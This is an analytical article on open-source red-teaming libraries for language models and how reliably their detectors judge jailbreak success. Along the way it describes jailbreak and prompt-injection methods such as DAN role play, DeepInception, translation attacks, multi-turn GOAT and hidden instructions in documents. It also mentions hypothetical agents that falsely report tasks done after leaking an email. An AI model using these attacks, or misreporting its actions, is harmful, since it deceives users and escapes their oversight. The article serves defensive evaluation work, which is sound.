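An agent account's record in a project was one of the strongest predictors of whether maintainers accepted its work. Good commit messages didn't make acceptance more likely. Other things being equal, pull requests with test code had about half the odds of acceptance of those without. This is odd because garak and PyRIT both require tests. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that tests written by AI may be unconvincing. These are correlations, and the pull requests with tests may have differed in other ways.

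The maintainers gave no reason for 39% of the pull request rejections. Another 12% of the rejected pull requests closed after a period of inactivity. New bugs or broken interfaces accounted for 10.5%, and poor design for 6%. Maintainers cited distrust of AI-written code in fewer than 2% of cases, although some of the unexplained rejections may have had the same cause.

Rabbi and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness, on each project before and after the change. It flagged new problems in 104 of the 675 pull requests. Their results for the five agents add up to 51 flagged pull requests among the 354 that maintainers merged (14%) and 29 among the 219 that they rejected (13%), so the reviewers' decisions had almost no relation to what the scanner found. Some alerts will have been false alarms, so this is weaker evidence of careless review than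 it first appears.

Some of the 675 in the sample may be ordinary bug fixes, because the search terms included "crash" and "race". The paper also gives two different figures, 0.79 and 0.62, for agreement between the two people who checked the Gemini model's labels.

The number of pull requests to garak or PyRIT that come from coding agents is unknown. Ecosyste.ms counts no bot pull requests for garak, but it only counts accounts marked as bots, and a person can submit an agent's code under their own name. If such submissions become common, the main difficulty will be catching redundant or ineffective probes. A scanner like Semgrep won't help much with this, because it looks for unsafe code and the code in these probes can be safe. To catch one, a reviewer has to run it against several real models and read the replies. Restricting contributions to approved people, as Inspect Evals did, only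 reduces how often reviewers have to do this.

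## How a library decides that an attack succeeded, and how often it is wrong

A reviewer can read the replies to one new probe, but a full run produces too many. According to garak's *Understanding detectors*, the tool's probes often generate tens of thousands of outputs, so software called detectors has to find the failures. Each detector scores a reply, and by default a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hit, according to garak's *Scan evaluation*. The attack success rate is calculated from these hits, so it includes any mistakes the detector makes.

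### Text matching, classifiers and judge models

A text-matching detector looks for particular words. Some search for a sign that the attack worked, such as the "[DAN]" label that certain jailbreak prompts instruct a chatbot to put before its answers, and miss successes that lack it. Others search for phrases like "I'm sorry" and count every reply without one as a success, so they raise false alarms when the model produces gibberish or changes the subject. Word lists also ignore context. In an example from garak's *Reading the results*, a keyword detector for slurs about mental disability fails 3 of 20 replies, or 15%. It would give the same score to a reply that used a slur as an insult and one that explained why people shouldn't use it. Still, text matching is fast and takes little compute, and a tester can see exactly why a reply got its score.

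A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to recognise, say, toxic text. It can catch insults that aren't on any word list. It tends to make mistakes on text unlike its training examples, such as a harmful answer told as a story or written in another language.

A judge model reads the reply along with written criteria, and usually the attacker's goal, so it can assess whether the answer would help the attacker. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes how PyRIT's developers moved to judges from simple checks for a password or the word "Sorry". The judges sometimes flagged off-topic replies and harmless ones that sounded dangerous. They also failed to flag harmful content that included disclaimers and polite language. A judge's accuracy can change with its instructions, its temperature (a setting for randomness) or the model behind it, so readers who know only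 that a judge model was used can't tell much about how far to trust a result.

### The Fujitsu comparison of 2024

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu (2024) measured how often the detectors in garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval were wrong. They ran the four tools against Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, using about 5,000 prompts, most of them from garak. Each tool sent its own attacks and scored the replies with its own detectors. The researchers then labelled 1,045 replies by hand and compared their labels with the tools' verdicts.

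The table gives the lowest and highest figures across the four models. "Context" attacks are meant to bring out biases about matters such as ethnicity, gender or religion.

| Tool | Type of attack | Reported success rate | Error margin, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Jailbreak | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2% |
| garak | Gradient-based | 36–51% | 0.05–0.2% |
| garak | Context | 11–25% | 13.2–26.4% |
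| garak | Code generation | 46–82% | 14.5–18.3% |
| PyRIT | Jailbreak | 7–30% | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT | Multi-turn | 9–45% | 0.1–22.7% |
| Giskard | Jailbreak | 8–57% | 3.1–12.6% |
| Giskard | Context | 16–40% | 0.2–15.6% |
| CyberSecEval | Code generation | 10–20% | 18.1–19.8% |
| CyberSecEval | Jailbreak | 45–51% | 10.7–14.3% |

Brokman and colleagues conclude that garak's attacks were the most effective, but that conclusion relies on success rates from garak's own detectors. For context attacks on Command R, garak reported a success rate of 23% with a larger error margin of 26.4%.

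That 26% was garak's highest margin, and the paper reports that it corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. It gives no formula for either figure, but they probably have different denominators. The margin seems to be the share of all labelled replies that the detector got wrong, and the 37% the share of real successes that it missed. For example, if 70 of 100 replies were real successes and the detector's only mistakes were missing 26 of them, it would be wrong on 26% of the replies and 37% of the successes (26 ÷ 70). The 37% is the relevant figure for somebody who wants to know how much a scan overlooks, but it is a worst case rather than garak's general error rate.

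The very small margins in the table are suspicious. Nine of the 40 are below 1%, including all four for garak's gradient-based attacks. The researchers labelled only 60 replies for that category, so a single mistake would produce a margin of 1.7%, and a margin of 0.05% is impossible if the margin is a share of labelled replies. These entries may be proportions with a percent sign added by mistake, in which case "0.2%" means 20%.

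This affects the paper's conclusion that PyRIT's detectors were the most reliable. As printed, the simple average of the margins is 8.1% for PyRIT, 8.8% for Giskard, 12.1% for garak and 15.8% for CyberSecEval. If the small entries are proportions, PyRIT's average rises to 12.3% and Giskard's to 11.2%, which gives Giskard the lowest average. Either way, PyRIT and Giskard, which relied mainly on judge models, have lower averages than the other two tools.

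The true error rates may also have been higher than these figures, because the researchers left out replies whose outcome was ambiguous, which are the ones a detector is most likely to get wrong.

Some of the mistakes in the paper's examples were simple. After one jailbreak, a chatbot replied that it was willing to produce "unethical" content. Giskard's text-matching rule treated "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it scored the reply as safe. In another case, garak's detector searched for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a reply that began "ANTI-DAN here!", without the colon. The detector failed to detect that the model had taken on the role, but ANTI-DAN is an exaggeratedly cautious character and the reply contained nothing harmful.

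Judge models made odder mistakes. One reply to a PyRIT attack contained both a refusal and an explanation of how to hide one's tracks online. The judge identified the harmful part but scored the attack as a failure because of the refusal. Giskard wrongly flagged a plain refusal to help hack a school's computers. Another model in its pipeline had invented a requirement that the chatbot offer users a way to report problems, and the refusal didn't offer one.

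### What the projects have changed since

The study used garak 0.9.0.14 and a development version of PyRIT 0.2.2, and both projects have changed their detectors since then. According to the release notes on SourceForge, garak 0.12.0 (July 2025) fixed a bug so that extended detectors run by default. The security-tool directory AppSec Santa says that garak 0.14.1 added confidence intervals for success rates and that 0.15.0 added a refusal detector that uses ModernBERT, a language model suited to classifying text.

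garak's developers now also test the detectors themselves. They run each one on replies with known labels and calculate its precision (the share of its hits that are real) and its recall (the share of real successes that it finds). As garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains, they then rank the detectors by an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score above 0.8 counts as "excellent" and one of 0.2 or less as "critical". Some of the labels come from language models, so a good score partly reflects agreement with other models. The developers haven't tested every detector. According to garak's reference documentation, the confidence intervals account for detector error only where test results exist and are otherwise calculated as if the detector were perfect. A narrow interval may therefore mean only that the run was large.

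Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside experts spent months writing and grading several hundred examples to test PyRIT's judges. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives results for several judges that run on GPT-4o. One checks only whether the reply is a refusal and counts everything else as a success, with a precision of 76% and a recall of 96%. Another checks whether the reply achieved the attacker's goal, with a precision of 89% and a recall of 70%. A second version of the goal judge has similar precision but a recall of only 55%.

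Accuracy also depends on the subject. When a GPT-4o judge rated harm on a scale from 0 to 1, it differed from the human graders by 0.16 on average for violence and by 0.34 for software exploits. For exploits, agreement was 0.49 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect, and Microsoft describes anything below 0.6 as weak.

This is progress, since users can now look up how often some detectors are wrong. But nobody seems to have repeated the Fujitsu comparison with current versions, so it is unclear which tool now has the most accurate detectors.

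### How detector errors distort a success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the success rate that an imperfect detector will report on average:

observed rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the same as recall. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the detector wrongly counts as successes.

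In their example, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the same judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. For system A, the true-positive rate works out at 0.76 and the false-positive rate at 0.16:

0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46

For system B the rates are 0.90 and 0.30:

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

The two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both, but System B looks considerably less safe because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their replies. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which a rule-based detector and a GPT-4 judge both often scored Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

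The same problem can affect garak's relative scores, which compare a target's pass rate with those of a "bag" of other models, according to garak's *Calibration*. If a detector makes more false alarms on the target than on the models in the bag, the target will look weak for its generation.

If both error rates are known for the target in question, a tester can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

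true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. But someone has to label replies from that particular target to find the error rates.

Microsoft's figures for PyRIT show how large the distortion can be. They are consistent with a test set of 395 replies, 191 of them real successes, so the false-positive rates can be calculated. The last two columns of the table apply the formula, assuming the judges would make mistakes at the same rates on another target.

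| GPT-4o judge in PyRIT | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Reported rate if 5% of attacks succeed | Reported rate if 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for a refusal | 96% | 28% | 32% | 62% |
| Checks the goal | 70% | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Checks the goal, second version | 55% | 8% | 10% | 31% |

If a model is well defended and only 5% of attacks succeed, about 85% of the attacks that the refusal judge marks as successful would be false alarms. The goal judge is better, but it would still report more than twice the true success rate. False alarms matter more as models improve, because there are more failed attacks for the detector to misjudge.

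Even when a detector correctly identifies that a model answered a request, the answer may not reveal a weakness, because the request may be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found that many were innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if a model had complied.

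### How counting attempts changes the rankings

"Attack success rate" can mean the share of replies that succeed or the share of goals that an attacker reaches at least once in several attempts. The second figure rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 1%, this gives about 60% for 90 attempts.

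Chouldechova and colleagues found this flaw in a published comparison, which gave a success rate of 89% for a method that changes a model's text-generation settings and 31% for GCG. The first method had 392 replies in which to find one success per goal, and GCG had one. They also sent Llama 2 7B the 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, although the judges weren't identical.

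In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested both the detector and the number of attempts. They ran eight attacks against Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B with 50 requests from AdvBench, giving 150 cases per attack. One detector searched for keywords and counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The other two were a trained classifier and Qwen3-30B acting as a judge.

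The judge followed StrongREJECT, a published set of scoring instructions. It decided whether the reply was a refusal (*r* = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rated how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it was, each from 1 to 5:

score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) ÷ 8

A score above 0.5 counted as a success. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for conviction would succeed with a score of 0.625, while a refusal always scores 0.

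The detectors' results differed most for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The keyword detector counted it as successful in 96.0% of cases, the classifier in 62.7% and the judge in 2.7%. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two detectors and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final replies they had selected from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

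The judge wasn't always the strictest. It rated DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction, as successful in 37.3% of cases, while the classifier rated it as successful in none.

Changing the number of attempts reversed another ranking. On Vicuna, with the judge as the detector, DeepInception scored 32% with one reply per request. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request scored 64%, but it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each. Nguyen and colleagues then gave DeepInception five replies and cut the rewording attack to one search of five rounds. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewording fell to 16%. The number of attempts doesn't explain the whole reversal, because the rewording attack also lost four of its five starting points.

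In a last experiment, they sent Llama 2 the 50 requests unchanged, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. In the main test, none of these plain requests had succeeded on Llama 2. With 100 attempts per request, the success rate was 100% with the keyword detector, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the judge. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some of these successes reflect a real weakness, since a user can ask again. The rest may come from detector errors, which accumulate over repeated attempts. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts has a 39.5% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 independent attempts.

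PyRIT's multi-turn attacks are exposed to this kind of error because, as Song explains, they stop as soon as the judge reports success. A single false positive ends the attack, and the goal is counted as reached.

The study shows convincingly that rankings can change, but I would not use it to choose an attack. The models are small, the researchers didn't repeat the full experiment to see how much the results vary, and nobody has checked the Qwen3 judge against independent labels. The same Qwen3 model wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which got the judge's highest average score, 52.7%.

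### Does a discovery tool need an accurate detector?

A defender of these libraries could reply that they exist to find problems, and that a person will read the hits and discard the false alarms. One confirmed harmful answer proves a weakness exists, whatever the success rate. garak's FAQ describes it as a way to discover unwanted outputs, and its maintainers' rule is that it is for discovery, not benchmarking. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt this use from their criticism.

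The argument works well for false alarms. Suppose 50 of a run's 1,000 replies are real successes. With the error rates in the table above, PyRIT's refusal judge would flag about 318 replies, including 48 of the 50. The better goal judge would flag 114, including 35 of the 50. Someone with time to read 318 replies is better off with the refusal judge, even though it gives a much less accurate success rate.

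garak's hit log contains only what the detectors flagged, so it can't be used to find missed successes. The 15 successes that the goal judge missed would appear only in the full report, among hundreds of genuine passes.

Repetition helps somewhat. garak sends each prompt several times, and if a detector misses 37% of successes at random, it has only about a 5% chance of missing three in a row. But many mistakes aren't random. If a model always leaves out the colon after "ANTI-DAN", the detector will miss all of those replies.

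The argument also fails when nobody reads the hits. NVIDIA packages garak as a container for NeMo Evaluator, its system for running standard model evaluations. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) describes a platform that offers garak through the same interface as lm-evaluation-harness, a benchmarking tool. These systems make it easy to run garak regularly and track the results, but a team can then copy the success rate to a dashboard without reading any replies. A true rate of 5% might appear there as 11% or 32%, depending on the judge.

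Testers could check for missed successes with little effort by reading a random sample of the passes as well as the hits. If a tester reads 100 randomly chosen passes and finds no missed success, the share of missed successes among all the passes is probably below 3%. The sample would also reveal a systematic mistake, such as the missing colon, if it was common enough to matter.

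## Which weaknesses the libraries test and which they leave out

Users can correct a detector's mistakes by rereading the replies from a scan, but they can't find a weakness this way if none of the probes tested for it. They mostly rely on a library's category labels to find out what it covers, and these labels can make the coverage look broader than it is.

### How developers label probes

Developers tag probes to link them to outside lists of risks. The best known is the Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Each risk has a number, and garak's tag for the first, prompt injection, is "owasp:llm01". Another list, MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, covers the techniques that attackers use against AI systems.

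garak users can select probes by these tags. According to the release notes on Safety CLI, reports can also group results by tag and show, for example, an overall score for prompt injection. This helps an auditor who knows OWASP's categories but has no idea what a module called "goodside" does.

One probe can have tags from several lists. In garak's GOAT probe, an attacking model talks to the target for up to five turns and adjusts its approach after each reply. The garak documentation gives this probe four tags: two from OWASP, one from the AI vulnerability database AVID, and one from CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A single successful attack can therefore count under several headings.

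Tags also go out of date when OWASP renumbers its list. garak's "agent breaker" probe attacks agents, which are models that can use tools such as a file system or an email account. Its documentation links to OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency, which is number 6. But the probe's tags are for numbers 1, 7 and 8, probably because they follow an earlier edition in which excessive agency was number 8. Anyone who uses the tag "owasp:llm06" to select probes for this risk will miss "agent breaker".

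Neither probe has an ATLAS tag. OffSec ML, a wiki on attacks against machine learning, labels garak with two ATLAS techniques, AML.T0051 (prompt injection) and AML.T0054 (jailbreaking), but these labels apply to the whole tool, so they don't help a user choose between probes.

A single probe is enough for a category to appear in a report, even if that probe tests little of the risk. Some of OWASP's risks, such as a compromised software supply chain, are hard to test by sending prompts to a model.

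### Prompt counts in 2024

Brokman and colleagues sorted about 35 kinds of attack into five categories to compare scanners. Their prompt counts show four tools as they were in the second half of 2024.

| Category | garak | PyRIT | Giskard | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 802 | 310 | 90 | 251 |
| Gradient-based | 41 | none | none | none |
| Context and continuation | 2,852 | none | 100 | none |
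| Code generation | 252 | none | none | 757 |
| Multi-turn | none | 20 | none | none |
| Total | 3,947 | 330 | 190 | 1,008 |

garak had by far the most prompts and covered four of the five categories, while each of the others covered two. However, 72% of garak's prompts were in the context and continuation category. The only garak attack that Brokman and colleagues list there is "continuation", which tests whether a model will complete a text with an offensive word. Most of garak's apparent size therefore came from variations on one test. The gradient-based category also contained a single attack, GCG, with only 41 prompts.

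This imbalance can change an overall score a lot. In garak's results for GPT-4o, the success rates were 55% for jailbreaks, 50% for gradient-based attacks, 11% for context and continuation, and 65% for code generation. The average of the four categories is 45%. If all 3,947 prompts count equally, the success rate is only 24%, because the context and continuation prompts outnumber all the others and rarely succeed.

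The other columns are less useful as measures of library size. Some attacks in PyRIT and Giskard were not ready to run, so the researchers built them by following the tools' instructions. Users could change the number of prompts in Giskard's context category through a setting in its code. Each of PyRIT's 20 multi-turn prompts led to a conversation, so they may have tested more than 20 fixed prompts would. CyberSecEval deliberately concentrated on code.

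The categories are loose. Brokman and colleagues put Giskard's tests for leaked information and badly formatted output in the same category as its tests for bias. To check garak's detectors on gradient-based attacks, they labelled replies to an attack called "Knownbad Signature", which seems unrelated to gradients, judging by its name. They had no category for instructions hidden in documents or for agents with tools.

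### How one family of probes can dominate an average

In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) used garak, which Galinkin helps maintain, to test whether models that reason through a problem in steps before answering are easier to attack than models that don't. They compared a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from each of three families (DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama), using 35 probes and sampling each three times per model.

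Seventeen of the 35 probes were versions of DAN, the role-play jailbreak. The scripting probes prompt a model for web code that could steal a user's data, and the ANSI probes prompt it for control codes that can interfere with a terminal. The table gives the average success rates for the three models in each group.

| Category | Probes | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
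| DAN role play | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Malware generation | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |
| ANSI control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| TAP | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |

Krishna and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 45.5% for the non-reasoning models and 42.5% for the reasoning models, and conclude that reasoning models are slightly more robust on average. If each of the seven categories counts equally, the reasoning models have the higher rate, at 45.1% compared with 44.4%.

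When every probe counts equally, a category's influence depends on how many probes it has:

weight of a category = probes in the category ÷ all probes

DAN's weight in the overall success rate is 17 ÷ 35, or 49%, and TAP's is 1 ÷ 35, or 3%. If a developer trained a model to resist the DAN prompts and their success rate fell by 20 percentage points, the overall rate would fall by 9.7 points. The same drop in TAP's success rate would lower the overall rate by 0.6 points.

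The main reason for the reversal is that TAP and the adversarial suffix, where the reasoning models did much worse, had only one probe each. TAP's gap of 32 points adds less than one point to the overall difference. DAN's weight doesn't explain the reversal on its own, since the reasoning models did slightly worse on those prompts too. Weighting the categories by their probe counts gives 47.2% and 43.8%, a little above the published averages, so the researchers may have combined the results differently.

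Equal weights for the categories aren't obviously better. The TAP percentages fit a total of 27 replies per model (81.5% is 22 out of 27), which would be nine prompts sent three times each. Such a small, regular number suggests that the probe sent stored prompts instead of running TAP's live search. The reasoning model was much weaker against TAP in the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs but stronger in the Llama pair, whose two models also came from different companies and differed in size.

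The study therefore gives little reason to call either group safer overall. Its category results are more useful because a company can weigh them according to its own product. For example, a company that displays a model's output on a web page should care a lot about cross-site scripting but may not care whether the model will pretend to be DAN.

### Coverage in late 2026

Developers have since filled some of the gaps from 2024. The table below draws on the projects' own documentation and Agent Security Index's comparison, *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026, updated 9 November). The entry for DeepTeam's multi-turn attacks comes from *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A tool marked "Not confirmed" may still have the feature.

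| Tool and latest release | Multi-turn attacks | Instructions hidden in documents or tools | Agents with tools | Images and audio | Languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak 0.17.1 (October 2026) | Yes, including GOAT | Yes, in documents | Yes, agent breaker | Audio probes, connectors for vision models | Yes, by translation |
| PyRIT 1.1.0 (September 2026) | Yes, including Crescendo and TAP | Yes, in stored files | Not confirmed | Yes, also video | Yes, by translation |
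| Promptfoo 0.125.1 (October 2026) | Yes, including GOAT | Not confirmed | Yes, according to Agent Security Index | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| DeepTeam 1.0.9 (November 2025) | Yes | Not confirmed | Yes, according to Agent Security Index | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| AI-Infra-Guard 4.6.9 (November 2026) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Yes, according to Agent Security Index | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

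A "yes" in this table can mean very different amounts of testing. According to AppSec Santa, garak's GOAT and agent breaker probes both arrived in version 0.15.0, which was current in mid-2026. Neither runs by default. When a user turns GOAT on with its standard settings, it tests only five harmful goals, picked at random from a public dataset. According to Sauter's *Introducing GOAT*, Promptfoo's version comes from the same research at Meta. Two of the "yes" entries for multi-turn attacks therefore partly describe the same technique.

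Microsoft's documentation gives an example in which PyRIT places hidden instructions in a storage account. A second target, such as a chatbot with access to that account, can then read them while doing another task. This is closer to a real attack than typing the same text into a chat window, but the tester has to set up both the storage account and the second target.

AI-Infra-Guard covers a different area from the others. It tests agents and the software around a model, and it also scans MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to a model through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

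Multilingual support has improved since 2024, when Brokman and colleagues found none in garak or CyberSecEval. According to OffSec ML, garak had multilingual support by July 2025, and its SourceForge release notes from that month mention translation tasks. Translated attacks test whether a model still refuses in another language, but they are less likely to include insults or scams that make sense only to speakers of that language. Both of garak's new probes are still marked as English.

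Some newer coverage is available only in commercial products. *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming* (Rivera Campos, 2025) announced a Giskard scanner that has more than 40 probes and adapts its attacks during a conversation. Giskard released it in its Hub product and described its open-source scanner as "basic heuristic testing".

### OpenRT's comparison

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory compared their own framework, OpenRT, with nine others. They counted only attack methods from peer-reviewed papers and treated variants of a method as one, which gave OpenRT 37 methods, DeepTeam 19 and PyRIT 9. This rule is stricter than counting probes or transforms, since seven numbered DAN prompts couldn't count as seven methods. The peer-review requirement puts PyRIT at a disadvantage because some of its attacks came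 from Microsoft's own security work.

OpenRT's developers made this comparison, which promotes their own framework and needs checking. They omit garak and Promptfoo. They give only OpenRT a "high" rating for how easily users can configure and extend it, and they list PyRIT as limited to text, although Microsoft's documentation describes converters for images, audio and video.

In experiments on 20 models, Wang and colleagues found that fixed, single-turn attacks often failed against recent models, while the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also found that harmful requests often got past text-based defences when part of the attack was in an image. A library made up mostly of fixed text prompts would therefore miss some of the most effective attacks.

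The pattern has exceptions. Mousetrap, a single-turn attack that hides a request in nested logic, succeeded more than 90% of the time on eight of the ten text models in one table. RedQueen, which uses several turns, stayed below 50% on all ten. The most successful attack, EvoSynth, scored 100% on every model, but several of OpenRT's developers also created EvoSynth, so an independent test would be more convincing.

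### Why the gaps persist

Fixed prompts are easy to share because the contributor needs only a list of texts and a detector, and the probe works on almost any model that accepts text. They are also cheap to run. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.2, several simple attacks used fewer than 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process and providers charge for), while Crescendo used 6.1 million.

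Agents are harder to test because the harm may come from what they do rather than what they write. An agent could reply "All done!" after forwarding a confidential email to an attacker. To catch this, a tester needs an environment with an inbox of emails and a way to check which messages the agent sent.

AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich, provides such an environment. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated applications such as email and banking, and hides an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. It then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it also did what the attacker wanted. Building the applications, tasks and checks takes far more work than adding another prompt to a list. The simulated applications also differ from the ones a company uses, so a good score doesn't prove that the company's agent is safe.

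garak's agent breaker attacks the user's own agent instead. The user describes the agent and its tools in a file, or the probe asks the agent what tools it has. An attacking model looks for weaknesses in each tool, writes an exploit and tries it in a new conversation. If the attempt fails, it uses the earlier replies to improve the next one, up to five attempts per tool by default.

This avoids building a simulation, but if the user relies on the agent to list its tools, the probe won't test any that the agent leaves out. The attacks arrive through direct conversation, so they don't test what happens when the agent reads a malicious document. According to garak's detector documentation, a judge model decides from the agent's replies whether an attack worked. The judge could miss the forwarded email, or count a file as deleted when the agent falsely reports deleting it. Testers also need to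 connect the agent to harmless copies of its tools, since a successful attack using the real ones could do damage.

Tests for flaws in a company's own application are even harder to share. For example, a shop's chatbot that can look up orders may let one customer see another's address. A test for this needs two customer accounts, order data and a rule about who may see what. Another company would have to replace nearly all of it to reuse the test.

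Giskard's developers tried to solve this by having a model generate tests from a description of the application and a list of safety requirements. This can produce relevant questions, but its accuracy depends on the description and the generated requirements. In the Fujitsu study, one of those requirements caused a false alarm. Brokman and colleagues recommend garak for teams that test many different uses of language models, and PyRIT for teams prepared to write their own tests. The shop would need to write its own tests even if it also ran garak.

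### What a clean scan means

A scan is clean when the detectors flag none of the replies. If the detectors are accurate, a clean scan means that the attacks in it failed against that version of the target with those settings. This is useful to know because anyone can try these public attacks.

A scan result applies only to the probes that ran. By default, garak does not run GOAT or agent breaker, although NVIDIA still states on garak's front page that the tool tries "all the probes it knows". A company could run a default scan on an agent that reads customer emails and get a clean report without having tested the agent's tools.

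A small probe also leaves a lot of uncertainty about the attacks it includes. If an attack succeeds in none of 27 independent replies, its true success rate could still be about 10%. Repeated replies to the same nine prompts aren't fully independent, so the uncertainty about the technique as a whole is probably even greater.

Resistance to one jailbreak does not reliably predict resistance to another. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DeepInception never succeeded against the model MiniMax-M2, but PAIR succeeded 90% of the time. The model would have received a perfect score from a library with DeepInception as its only jailbreak.

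A probe's settings can also hide successful attacks. By default, garak's GOAT probe stops and passes its results to the detector as soon as any of several parallel conversations produces a jailbreak. Users can instead set it to wait until all the conversations have ended. According to garak's documentation, jailbreaks in only some of the conversations may then never reach the detector, so the scan can show no jailbreak even though the probe's own judge found one.

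The choice of target matters as much as the choice of probes. Agent Security Index advises buyers to check that a tool can attack their real application and not just the underlying model. garak can do this through its connector for web services, but many scans send probes straight to the model provider, which leaves out the company's instructions, documents and permissions. A scan of the model behind the shop's chatbot could find no problems even if the chatbot let any customer read another's address.

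## What happens to old probes as models and code change

A scan result applies to one version of a model and one version of a probe library, and both keep changing. A probe that found real problems in 2023 may find none today because models now resist the attack in general, because they refuse only the specific prompt stored in the probe, or because the probe's code no longer works properly. A crash is easy to notice, but a report records the first two cases identically as passes.

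### Attacks that stop working

Developers train models against the attacks they know about. They did this with the Anthropic dialogues behind garak's first adaptive probe.

In a calibration file from May 2025, garak's maintainers recorded how a group of models did on each probe. On the cached AutoDAN prompts, the detector that looks for signs of the DAN character found none in any model's replies, so its results can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Training may have defeated the attack, or the stored strings may never have worked on these models. A second detector, which looks for refusal phrases, passed only 67% of the same replies, meaning it recognised no refusal in about a third of them.

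Old attacks can still work. On variants of the DAN 11.0 prompt, the pass rate averaged 41%, so the models still took on the role in more than half of the attempts. The standard deviation was 46 percentage points, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most of the models must have either resisted nearly every time or given in nearly every time.

### Prompts that a model may recognise

Public prompts can also enter training data by accident when a developer collects text from the web. A model might then refuse a famous jailbreak because its training data included articles quoting that exact text, but still comply when the same trick is reworded.

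Models retain some public text. garak's "leakreplay" probes test for this by asking a model to fill in or continue passages from sources such as newspapers. In the May 2025 file, models supplied the missing text from *Guardian* articles in about 13% of replies, although some of these may have been good guesses. Attack material is just as easy to collect. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a public repository containing 1,803 replies to jailbreak attempts in plain text, 940 of them marked as successful.

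Nobody seems to have shown that a model passed a garak or PyRIT probe because it had memorised the prompt. A tester could check by running each stored prompt alongside several new ones that use the same technique. If the model refuses the old prompt but answers the new ones, the pass is little evidence that the weakness is gone. The test wouldn't show whether the developer had trained on the prompt deliberately, but somebody deciding whether to trust the result hardly needs to know that.

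### Code that stops working

Version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library changed how programs call the company's chat models. Chu and colleagues examined 27 safety benchmark repositories and found that 21 used this library. Six of those 21 had problems with it. Four used the old calls without specifying which version to install, and two mixed old and new calls, so no single version would run all their code.

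The two people testing the repositories fixed these problems independently. One rewrote the calls using OpenAI's migration guide, while the other wrote adapters or altered the library. Both got the code running, but two papers could report results on the same benchmark from different programs.

Maintained libraries also have to keep up with changes in models and code. According to NVIDIA's front page, garak's OpenAI connector works only with recognised models, because the interface it has to use depends on the model. Version 0.12.0 of garak added support for Python 3.13 and removed a connector for the hosting service OctoAI, according to its release notes on SourceForge.

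Libraries also change their own interfaces. The front page of March 2024 listed a module called "knownbadsignatures". A May 2025 copy on Ecosyste.ms gives the same description for "av_spam_scanning". The default probe list in one edition of NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* includes "xss", but a later edition has "web_injection" instead, so a script that selects "xss" by name may no longer work. Giskard changed some identifiers in version 3.0 of its commercial Hub, and its *Release Notes* (2026) advise users to read the migration guide before updating their scripts.

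### How often safety benchmarks run

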